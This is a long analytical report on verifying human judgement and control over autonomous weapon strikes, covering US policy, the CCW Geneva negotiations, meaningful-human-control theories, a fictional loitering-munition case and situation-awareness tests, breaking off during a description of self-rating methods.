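# Verifying that a commander understood the situation and made a deliberate decision before an autonomous weapon engaged

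## Autonomous weapons and the place of the human decision

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it includes weapons that do not use artificial intelligence as well as those that do. For example, a drone that searches an area by itself and dives on whatever matches a stored description of an enemy radar is an autonomous weapon, but a drone whose pilot picks every target over a radio link is not.

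Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where. Yet the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, binds people, not machines. It requires those who plan and order attacks to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. In September 2026 the states in the main diplomatic forum on these weapons agreed by consensus that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. States have done much less work on how to show, for a particular strike, that a human had understood the situation and made a decision. Public information often does not show even how far a human took part in a given attack.

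### From detection to strike

In an attack, a sensor first detects an object. Someone, or a program, then identifies it as a tank, a truck or a person, and selects it from the other candidates to attack. Finally, the weapon engages it. An engagement is a single application of force to a target. Before the engagement, there must also be a judgement, which no sensor supplies, about whether the law permits an attack on this object, at this moment, with these people nearby.

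Machines have long helped detect targets and steer weapons to them, but the legal argument is about target selection. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon. Selection is also hard to observe from outside, because the same launcher can fire the same missile whether or not a person chose the target. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the diplomatic talks in Geneva, the United States gave the example of a missile with software that recognises enemy tanks. US policy classes the missile as semi-autonomous if the operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter over an area and find a tank itself.

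The operator is the person who launches, supervises or can stop the weapon, and the commander is the person with authority to order or authorise the attack. One person may fill both roles in a small unit, but in a larger operation the commander may never see the operator's screen, and the operator may not know why the commander wanted the attack. One person may then know the scene while another has authority over the strike, so anyone verifying "the human decision" has to specify whose decision they mean.

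### Three places for the human decision

A human can approve each strike, supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, or authorise a mission in advance. Military writers call these arrangements "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop". The last label is slightly misleading, because a person still decides to send the weapon. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) explains how the Department of Defense uses the three terms in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

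Where a human approves each strike, the weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The US category for such weapons includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no further guidance after launch. At best, the operator decides shortly before the strike and about a particular target, and can refuse after seeing, for example, a farmhouse beside the tank. Approval also involves a visible act, such as pressing a button or giving an order, though the act alone reveals little about the thought behind it.

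Under supervision, the weapon selects and engages targets on its own while an operator watches and can halt it. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) described most of the systems then in service that could acquire and engage targets autonomously as defensive. They worked under human supervision, and their users meant them to fire autonomously only when an engagement would be over too quickly for a human to respond. The speed that justifies the automation also reduces the operator's chance to intervene. That chance depends on the decision window, the time between the moment the operator can see what needs deciding and the last moment at which a refusal still takes effect. If the window is shorter than a person needs to look and think, the operator has no real power to stop the engagement. An operator's inaction is also ambiguous evidence, because the operator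 may have agreed with the engagement or missed it.

Advance authorisation moves the decision to before launch. The World Economic Forum's example was the loitering weapon, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target. In 2017 these were the only offensive weapons known to acquire and engage targets autonomously. Humans set the loitering time, the area and the categories of target beforehand. The commander therefore decides about a kind of object in a place over a period, and a sound decision could become wrong if circumstances change before the weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. States and lawyers disagree about whether such an authorisation can count as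 human judgement over each strike that follows.

Real operations mix these arrangements. A commander may authorise an area and a time, and an operator may then supervise within those limits and approve some strikes individually. The useful unit for checking an attack is therefore the decision point, a moment when a named person can approve, refuse or stop the attack and the weapon's behaviour depends on that choice. A mission may have several decision points, or only one that comes hours before the strike. The system's label does not show how many a particular mission had.

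### Software that only recommends targets

Armed forces also use software that proposes targets but does not fire weapons. It combines data from cameras, radars or intercepted signals to produce a list of candidate targets. An officer accepts or rejects each candidate, and a separate weapon carries out any strike. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, because a human selects the target, at least formally.

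Human judgement can also be in doubt when a person approves the target. Suppose an analyst sees a building outlined on a screen with a label and a score beside it, and accepts it within seconds without opening the underlying images. The machine has then in effect chosen the target. Researchers use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. A commander who spends a morning studying an empty stretch of sea before releasing an autonomous weapon into it may have exercised more judgement than an officer who approved forty recommended targets in the same time.

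In March, a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026) described growing concern over AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. In all of these systems, a human nominally makes the decision. The diplomatic texts on autonomous weapons do not cover software whose recommendations a person must approve, but showing that the approval was real requires much the same evidence as showing that a commander deliberately decided to use an autonomous weapon.

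### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, is the best-known national policy on the subject. The new text, which Scharre (2023) annotates, governs the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Its central requirement is that the design of these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

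The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require human approval for every strike. It also sets no measure for "appropriate", such as a minimum time to look at a target or a minimum amount of information on the screen. More important for verification, the requirement concerns what a weapon's design makes possible, so an operator could still use a fully compliant weapon without thinking.

The directive's text appears not to have changed since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still used its definitions to explain US policy, and Sari (2026), a legal study of target selection, cites the version of 25 January 2023. Sari also notes that the glossary defines the operator as "a person", so a human must make any assessment that the directive reserves for the operator.

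### The Geneva texts

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the treaty's parties and chaired since 2024 by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The 18 December 2025 version of its running draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons whose target parameters were set by a human, so the draft covers advance authorisation.

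The draft's central sentence states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. States should ensure it through measures that include the following:

- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations, in particular the effects of identification, selection and engagement;
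- making sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of autonomous engagements;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or fitting it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it;
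- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Most of these measures concern limits and machinery, and an inspector could check them by examining the weapon and its orders, but the human assessment in the first item happens in somebody's head. The draft supports this assessment indirectly. States should provide understandable interfaces and training, use testing and instruction to make sure people understand what the weapons can and cannot do, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. States must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of the law. The draft does not prescribe how an investigator would establish that the assessment took place.

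The group adopted its final report at the end of its last session, formally on 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. A week later, when in den Bosch presented it to a preparatory committee, he described its characterisation of the weapons, its requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, its measures to reduce risk, and its provisions on responsibility. His speech is available in an automatic transcript, which the UN does not treat as an official record (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

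Two changes made before that report was finished bear on the human decision. On 3 September, in den Bosch told delegates that he had altered the paragraph on understanding. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, he reasoned, the revised draft required instead that people be able to understand, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. His later summary of the final report kept the requirement that it be possible to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. The December draft had aimed at actual understanding, whereas a clear manual and a well-designed screen could satisfy the newer wording even if the operator on duty understood nothing.

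The other change concerns which weapons the text covers. On the last evening, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record that the characterisation depends on the words "is capable of", not on a system's purpose or primary function. He distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class remains covered. In the American example, by contrast, a tank-seeking missile's category changes with each use. Classing weapons by capability prevents a state from exempting one by redescribing its purpose. However, it does not show what a person decided in a particular attack, because a weapon capable of choosing its own target may have struck a tank that a person picked.

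### The loss of "traceability"

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, called the final report significantly watered down. It said the report dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed its legal scope to international humanitarian law. The group named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

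The record of the negotiations fits that account. The December 2025 draft contained none of the four terms, but they were in the draft by July. The ICRC's working paper cites paragraph 39(c) as requiring all four for the operation and functioning of the weapons, and urges states to keep it. On 2 September, according to another United Nations transcript, Mexico welcomed the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability and called them foundations for human control and accountability. The next day den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard terms in paragraph 39 as agreed concepts of humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning. He kept the paragraph and added clarifications. The following week Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Austria did not name the four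 terms, so the specific claim about them rests on Human Rights Watch's account.

Traceability here means that someone can follow an outcome back to its causes. If an autonomous weapon hit a bus, an investigator would want the sensor data on which the weapon classified the bus as a target, the software version, the limits the commander had set, any warning on the operator's screen, and the time of any command to stop. A traceability requirement would oblige a state to build and run the weapon so that investigators could get this information. Otherwise, they would have to rely on what the manufacturer and the armed force happened to store, and a duty to investigate incidents would be less useful if there were no records to examine.

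Because the group's elements are not binding law, deleting the paragraph removed only a prospective requirement, and any state remains free to keep full records. The paragraph also concerned the weapon's functioning, and even a perfect trace of the machine could show that a warning appeared on the screen at 02:14 without showing whether the operator read it. The other three terms also matter for the human decision. An operator cannot form a sound expectation of what an unpredictable weapon will do, and an unreliable one may not stop when commanded. If nobody can explain why the weapon selected a target, an operator who approves the selection must rely largely on trust.

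### Where states stand, and the Review Conference

The argument over new rules is only partly about whether humans should stay in control. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but that states should choose the forms and methods of that control themselves. It also said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons can bring large advantages, including for humanitarian aims. bdnews24 reported that the United States, like Russia, considers existing law sufficient and opposes a new binding instrument. In its 2020 statement, the United States asked whether the worry is about a type of weapon or about how people use weapons. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that opposed a global ban, argued that once a human has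 authorised an engagement against a target or group of targets, the later steps can run autonomously and the human remains accountable for the result.

Türkiye joined the September consensus with reservations that it asked the Chair to record. It reads the references to control and human judgement as creating no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and as not requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It understands the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. It also declared that nothing in the report should oblige a state to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

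The ICRC wants such an instrument and supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation. It asked to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Such objects are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. The additions would make advance authorisation safer because the commander would have less to foresee. The ICRC also argued that testing in realistic and variable conditions is essential for human control to be meaningful.

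States debated these positions at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026. After the September session, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, it asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The conference, which works by consensus, agreed to less. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

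Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. So for the next two years, no treaty written for autonomous weapons will oblige a state to keep evidence of what its commanders and operators understood. If Russia's view on methods of control and Türkiye's on source code prevail in the new talks, an eventual instrument may still let the state that carried out the attack decide what form that evidence takes and who can see it.

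## The requirement broken into claims that can be tested

"Human judgement and control" over an attack has to be tested as several separate claims. It covers what a person knew, how much time they had, how they decided and whether the weapon responded as commanded, and any of these can fail while the rest hold. Roff and Moyes give an example in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), first written for the Geneva talks of April 2016. They argue that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, with no clear awareness of what is happening, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. An investigator who checked only that a human was present and that the button worked would find nothing wrong.

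### ICRAC's conditions and Sharkey's five levels

An early list of what else to look for came in ICRAC's *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014). ICRAC is a group of experts who campaign on military robots, and has no connection with the Red Cross. It set out three minimum conditions for meaningful control:

- The commander or operator has full awareness of the target area and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning.
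- That person takes an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, on whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and on the likely and possible accidental effects.
- There is a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

"Full" awareness is a poor standard for a test, because no soldier has it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, asked instead for enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what the operator knows about the target, the weapon and the context. An examiner can test this by listing the facts on which the lawfulness of the attack depends, then finding out whether the operator had them.

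Sharkey based the conditions on psychology in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which he wrote while chairing ICRAC. People have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slow, deliberative one. Deliberation takes up attention and memory, so stress or a demand for a quick answer easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning then takes over, and it resolves ambiguity without registering any doubt. Someone who sees men loading farm tools onto a truck may mistake the tools for rifles. A man shooting at a wolf that is after his goats looks hostile to an observer who does not look for the wolf. Sharkey also attributes automation bias to automatic reasoning.

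Sharkey then graded the ways of sharing the work between person and machine, a scheme he had discussed at greater length in an earlier chapter, *Staying in the loop* (2016):

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
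5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

He considered level 1 ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if someone shows that the operator really deliberates, though people are tempted to take the top item on a ranked list. He rejected level 3 because of experimental evidence of automation bias, and level 5 because it leaves the human nothing to decide.

Sharkey objects to level 4, the short veto, for two reasons. First, an operator with only a few seconds has no time for doubt and falls back on automatic reasoning. His example is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. Second, under a veto the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, whereas humanitarian law presumes in favour of protecting civilians. A longer veto period would address only the first objection.

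The argument about time is weaker as a general rule. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a fighter pilot has meaningful control even when relying entirely on sensors and processors, with only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. A fixed minimum time would therefore rule out some decisions that most people accept. The time needed depends on how much there is to check, which is more for a cargo truck near a village than for a fighter in empty sky.

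### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, started from the purpose of having a human involved and identified three functions. As a fail-safe, the human prevents a malfunction from resulting in an attack on civilians or excessive incidental harm. As what they call a catalyst for accountability, the human secures the conditions under which a court can hold someone responsible. As a moral agent, the human ensures that a person and not a machine makes decisions about life, bodily integrity and property.

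A person can serve one of these functions without serving the others. A court can still hold an officer accountable for approving every nomination unread, but that officer is useless as a fail-safe and has hardly acted as a moral agent. Finding a name and a signature after a strike is therefore the easiest part of the check.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also disagreed with Sharkey about the levels. They would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 could suffice for a target that humans had already chosen during planning, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They slightly redefined level 4 as supervision with the power to override, and would accept it only for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. They rejected level 5 unless the limits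 on space and time are so tight that humans still reliably make the targeting decision.

The dispute over level 3 is largely empirical. Sharkey expects approval to decay into habit, while Amoroso and Tamburrini think good training and design can prevent this. They want the system to show its data in a form humans can understand, along with the reasons for recommending a target. They concede that many systems based on deep neural networks could not yet do this. Either side could be right about a particular weapon and crew, so someone has to check the approvals that crew gives.

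### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help an injured neighbour and still stay indoors. His way of deciding does not respond to the reasons he recognises.

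Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to people and machines acting together. Their "tracking" condition requires the people and machines together to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind the system and to the relevant facts around it. For example, the system's behaviour should change if children walk into the target area. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold that person responsible for its effects.

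The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even if everyone acts in good faith.

The account is too permissive to serve as a check on a particular strike. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, so a strike could pass even if the operator on duty contributed nothing. Being "in a position to understand" is also a weaker requirement than understanding, and the Geneva draft was weakened in the same way when it changed from understanding a weapon to being able to understand it. Control also doesn't make a strike lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for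 an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions. In that case, proof that the commander made the decision would also be proof of the commander's guilt.

### Four claims

These proposals overlap enough to yield four claims about a decision point, each open to evidence for and against.

The claim of understanding is that the person responsible correctly perceived the target, its surroundings and the weapon's state, grasped what they meant, and had a sound expectation of what would follow. iPRAW, an international panel on the regulation of autonomous weapons, also includes awareness of the environment and the system's mode in understanding. Correct answers to questions about the scene would support the claim, as would remarks made at the time that match the sensor data. The claim fails if the operator believed the weapon was only observing when it was armed, or if a crucial image never appeared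 on the screen.

Sari makes this claim more precise by dividing the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and establishing which individual object the attack will hit. An operator can do the first three well and fail at the fourth, for instance by correctly judging a lorry to be military and then losing track of it among other lorries.

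Opportunity is the claim that the person could have refused. They needed a long enough decision window, the authority to say no, a control within reach and enough attention to spare. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, argues from existing law that people must at least be able to intervene enough to meet whatever humanitarian-law duties they bear in the operation. Trials support the claim if trained operators complete the necessary checks within the decision window. A standing order to approve everything above a certain score refutes it, as does a second weapon that needs the person's attention in the same half-minute.

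The claim of deliberation is that the person weighed reasons for and against the attack and that the choice depended on them. Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* distinguishes this from understanding, saying that someone must have information about the attack and also weigh it up to decide whether the attack is acceptable. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which combines earlier proposals into one framework, has headings for awareness, choice of weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability, but none for weighing. Evidence of deliberation includes a question to a colleague, a delay to get a better view, and a record of refusing similar targets when the facts differed. An approval given before the image had loaded refutes the claim.

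Effect is the claim that the operator's choice controlled what the weapon did. It requires that the munition waited for approval, struck the object the operator had approved, and would not have struck if the operator had refused. The weapon's own log and tests of its abort function can help test this claim. The claim fails if the weapon was already committed to the strike before the approval arrived, or if it hit a different object, such as the next vehicle in a column.

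All four claims must hold for the same decision point. An operator might understand the situation but be unable to stop the attack because the abort link is dead, or have a working link but be reading something else. iPRAW accepts that its concept can cover authority shared among several people, but an investigator then has to establish who knew what and whether they told each other.

### The counterfactual test for deliberation

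Deliberation leaves no direct trace, so the test for it is whether the operator would have refused if the relevant facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this kind of hypothetical test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to separate knowledge from lucky belief. For example, a television viewer might leave the room during a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees the winning point and concludes that Federer is champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer had a good reason for this true belief, but would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

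Applied to an operator, Nozick's two conditions become:

- if the target had not been a lawful one, the operator would not have approved it;
- if the target had been a lawful one, even in somewhat different circumstances, the operator would have approved it.

Someone who approves everything meets the second condition but fails the first, and someone who refuses everything does the reverse. A high refusal rate alone therefore proves no more than a high approval rate. The test also rules out a good result as evidence, tempting as it is to rely on one, because even if the lorry turns out to have been full of shells, the operator may have been right in the same way as the television viewer.

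The information an operator bases a decision on matters as much as the decision itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background. An operator can similarly rely on the machine's confidence score, approving high scores and refusing low ones, and appear discriminating while ignoring the scene. To expose this, an examiner has to change the scene and keep the score constant, for example by putting civilians in a vehicle that the software still rates at 95 per cent.

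The changed facts must be ones that the operator could have seen. If people were hiding under a tarpaulin, a failure to refuse is evidence about the sensors, not about deliberation. The operator doesn't need a perfect record to pass. Fischer and Ravizza required that a person's way of deciding respond to strong reasons across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, and someone has to choose that range and the acceptable error rate before testing begins.

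On Fischer and Ravizza's view, imagining different facts helps reveal a disposition that was at work in the real case, so examiners don't need to rerun the actual strike, which would be impossible. They can look for that disposition in the operator's other decisions, or test for it by inserting a deliberately wrong target nomination into an exercise. The weak point is the inference from exercise to combat, because someone who rejects wrong targets in a quiet training room may stop checking them after ten hours on duty.

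Another difficulty is that a fast, well-trained response can pass the test. The fighter pilot may react correctly to every relevant change without the slow reasoning that Sharkey wants. This hardly matters for recognising a target, but it matters for weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage, where there is often no familiar pattern to recognise. A test that only varies the type of vehicle would not check how the commander weighs harm, so the test cases have to include close judgements about harm as well as obvious mistakes.

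### A lorry, 40 seconds and an approval after 12

This case and its numbers are fictional. A loitering munition circles above a supply road and needs an operator's approval for each strike. It nominates a lorry as a military cargo vehicle and displays a score of 91 out of 100. The operator has a 40-second decision window in which she can refuse the strike or cancel her approval, and the munition will pull away. She approves after 12 seconds and does not cancel. The munition hits the lorry at second 44.

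In earlier trials, trained operators needed about 25 seconds to check the load, the surrounding road and the map of protected sites, so the window was long enough if she had no other task. She approved in about half that time. She may have skipped some checks, or she may have begun them before the software nominated the lorry, which is when the clock started. She also had 28 seconds left to change her mind, so what she did after approving matters too.

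Suppose she had followed the lorry for six minutes before the nomination and had seen soldiers load crates onto it. At second 4 she opened the rear camera view and told a colleague that nobody was on the load. She kept that view open until the window closed. In an exercise the month before, she had refused a lorry with the same score because people were sitting on the cargo. This record supports the claims that she understood the situation and that she made a deliberate decision. But if the lorry had passed under trees on the way, she also needed a reason to believe that the one that came out was the one she had watched.

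Suppose instead that she again approved after 12 seconds, but had been steering another munition until second 7 and opened no additional view. Her previous thirty approvals had each taken between 10 and 14 seconds, and in the exercise she had approved the lorry with people on it. This evidence points strongly against deliberation, and five seconds of attention make real understanding unlikely. Opportunity is also doubtful because the unit had given her two weapons to handle at once, which would be the fault of whoever arranged the work.

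The munition's log provides most of the evidence on whether the commander's approval had an effect. If the munition received the approval at second 12, began its dive at second 13 and struck the lorry she had approved, the approval caused the strike. If the dive began at second 9, the approval had no effect, however carefully she had considered it. To show that a cancellation would also have worked, the armed force needs tests of the same software version under similar radio conditions.

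The commander who authorised strikes on the road may know that the shells were meant for an attack that night, while the operator knows only that a farmhouse stands 60 metres away. Neither can judge alone whether the expected harm to the family in the house is excessive. Unless one of them told the other what they knew, nobody made that judgement, even if both did their own parts conscientiously.

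| Evidence | Understanding | Opportunity | Deliberation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times of nomination, approval and impact | Weak, since she may have watched earlier | Gives the length of the window | Can refute it if there was no time to look, but cannot prove it | Needs the weapon's log beside it |
| Copy of the operator's screen | Sets a limit on what she could have seen | Refutes it if the decisive fact appeared too late | Fixes which facts the counterfactual test may vary | None |
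| Views opened, questions asked, remarks to colleagues | Supports it if they match the scene | Reveals competing tasks | Supports it if they concern reasons to refuse | None |
| Answers to questions about the scene during exercises | Direct, but about the exercise | Little | Little | None |
| Responses to seeded errors | Some | Shows that refusing is practicable | The nearest thing to the counterfactual test, but about a habit | None unless the weapon is connected |
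| Tests of the abort function | None | Shows how late a refusal still works | None | Strong |
| Weapon's log and point of impact | None | Confirms when the weapon committed itself | None | Direct |
| Operator's account afterwards | Useful where details match the record | Can reveal pressure to approve | Weak alone, because of memory and self-interest | None |

### Can anyone verify a state of mind?

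A sceptic will object that breaking the requirement into testable claims gives false precision, because understanding and deliberation are mental states that nobody can observe. Two operators with identical logs may have had different thoughts. A state could also train its crews to produce the right records, for example by always opening the rear camera if that counts as evidence of care.

The usual reply is that courts regularly convict people of theft and murder even though no one can observe a defendant's intention. A judge infers knowledge and intent from what the person did, said and had in front of them. For example, if a driver turned off the headlights just before a police checkpoint, a judge can infer that the driver knew the checkpoint was there.

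The reply shows that inference about minds is possible, but it gives less support to the particular inference needed here. Defendants often leave extensive evidence of preparation and concealment, whereas the operator may leave only one click and 12 seconds of silence, and a careful approval can look exactly like a careless one. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves expect cases with autonomous weapons in which a court cannot establish intent, knowledge or recklessness. Unlike a court, however, an armed force can arrange in advance for the evidence to exist, by designing screens on which real checking leaves traces and by testing crews with cases they do not expect. Surprise tests are also harder to pass by rote than a check that counts how many windows the operator opened.

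The objection does not apply to opportunity and effect, because they concern time, authority and machinery. If either claim is false, the human decision was not real, whatever the operator was thinking. The two mental claims are usually easier to disprove than to prove. An approval half a second after the image appeared rules out deliberation over that image, but no single record can prove that the operator deliberated.

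The burden of proof also differs from that in a criminal trial. If a court doubts whether an operator knew about the family in the farmhouse, it must acquit her of knowingly attacking them. The same doubt counts against a state that claims she took the family into account, because her acquittal does not show that anyone considered them.

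## Measuring whether the operator understood the situation

Psychologists have spent decades testing how well pilots, drivers, surgeons and soldiers know what is going on around them. They call this knowledge situation awareness, and their tests are the best-developed way to check whether an operator understood the situation. Researchers often use them to compare displays or training courses. An investigator has the harder task of finding out what one operator understood before one strike.

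Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), proposed the usual definition in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, compared 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, and found that all of them referred to it. If an operator has to decide whether a munition should strike a lorry, an examiner could ask one question at each level:

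- Perception: "How many people are within 60 metres of the lorry?"
- Comprehension: "Is the lorry carrying military supplies, and what have you seen that makes you think so?"
- Projection: "Where will the lorry be when the munition reaches it, and who will be nearby?"

The examiner can likewise ask whether the weapon is armed, what it may do in that state, and how soon it will be too late to stop it. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. She may count four people correctly but mistake farm workers for soldiers, or recognise a military lorry but not foresee that it will be passing a school in 20 seconds.

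Some researchers think the levels oversimplify awareness. Moens and colleagues describe a rival view in which awareness is a loop, where people's expectations guide what they look for and what they find changes their expectations. An operator who expects ammunition on this road will look for crates, find them, and perhaps miss the wounded man lying between them. Examiners therefore need some scenes that contradict what the operator has reason to expect.

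### Freezing the simulation

Endsley also devised the most common test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Before an exercise, analysts work out what the operator needs to know for each decision and write questions about it. During the exercise, the examiner freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, hides the displays, asks the questions and then resumes the exercise. The examiner scores the answers against the true state of the simulation, or against the answers of experts who had full knowledge of it.

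In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight-simulator experiment, participants answered 38 written questions while the simulation was frozen, which happened six times for up to five minutes each. They had to turn to the right to write, so they could not see the flight displays. The researchers added up the correct answers to get a single score.

A single score is too coarse for decisions about force, so examiners need to look at each answer. Suppose two operators each answer eight of ten questions correctly. The first was wrong about the wind and the munition's remaining fuel, while the second missed the presence of children and a farmhouse. Only the first was ready to decide, even though their scores were equal.

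An operator can also get credit on SAGAT for knowledge that played no part in her decision. Moens and colleagues report the objection that the questions cue memory. An operator who is asked "Was anyone sitting on the load?" may recall two figures she had not thought about until then. Another weakness is that experts choose the questions. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* repeats the criticism that such tests of drivers start from preconceived ideas of what awareness is. An operator who missed the ambulance behind the lorry can still get full marks if nobody thought to ask about it.

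The method works outside the laboratory if events move slowly enough. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a test of military command post staff during a training exercise. Twice a day, at set times, the exercise paused until each person had answered a questionnaire on their screen. Set times make the test easier to organise, but they let people prepare, so an examiner learns less about what they know at an ordinary moment.

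### Questions while the task continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze. The examiner asks the operator one question at a time while she keeps working with all the displays visible, and she can wait to answer until it suits her. The examiner records whether the answer was right and how long it took. If the operator takes two seconds to say how far the farmhouse is from the road, she probably knew the distance or exactly where to look, whereas 12 seconds suggests she probably had to search for it.

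This suits a job in which nobody has to memorise what is permanently on the screen. The response time is ambiguous, though, because a slow answer may come from an operator who understands the scene well but is busy. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores correlate with workload. Letting operators postpone their answers also means that the test samples calmer moments, when misunderstandings are less likely. And a question can create the awareness it is supposed to measure, because someone who hears "Is anyone near the lorry?" will look.

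A 2025 experiment, *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*, combined SPAM questions with eye-tracking and heart-rate data. The researchers broke the controllers' work into steps, assigned each step to one of Endsley's levels and wrote questions to match. Examiners could use the same procedure for weapon crews. They would have to write down what an operator must know at each step, which is useful even before anyone answers a question.

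### Self-ratings

It is much cheaper to ask operators how well they understood. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, the operator fills in rating scales after the task. A common short version has three ratings from 1 to 7: how well she understood the situation, how much attention it demanded, and how much attention she had to give. The score is

understanding − (demand − supply).

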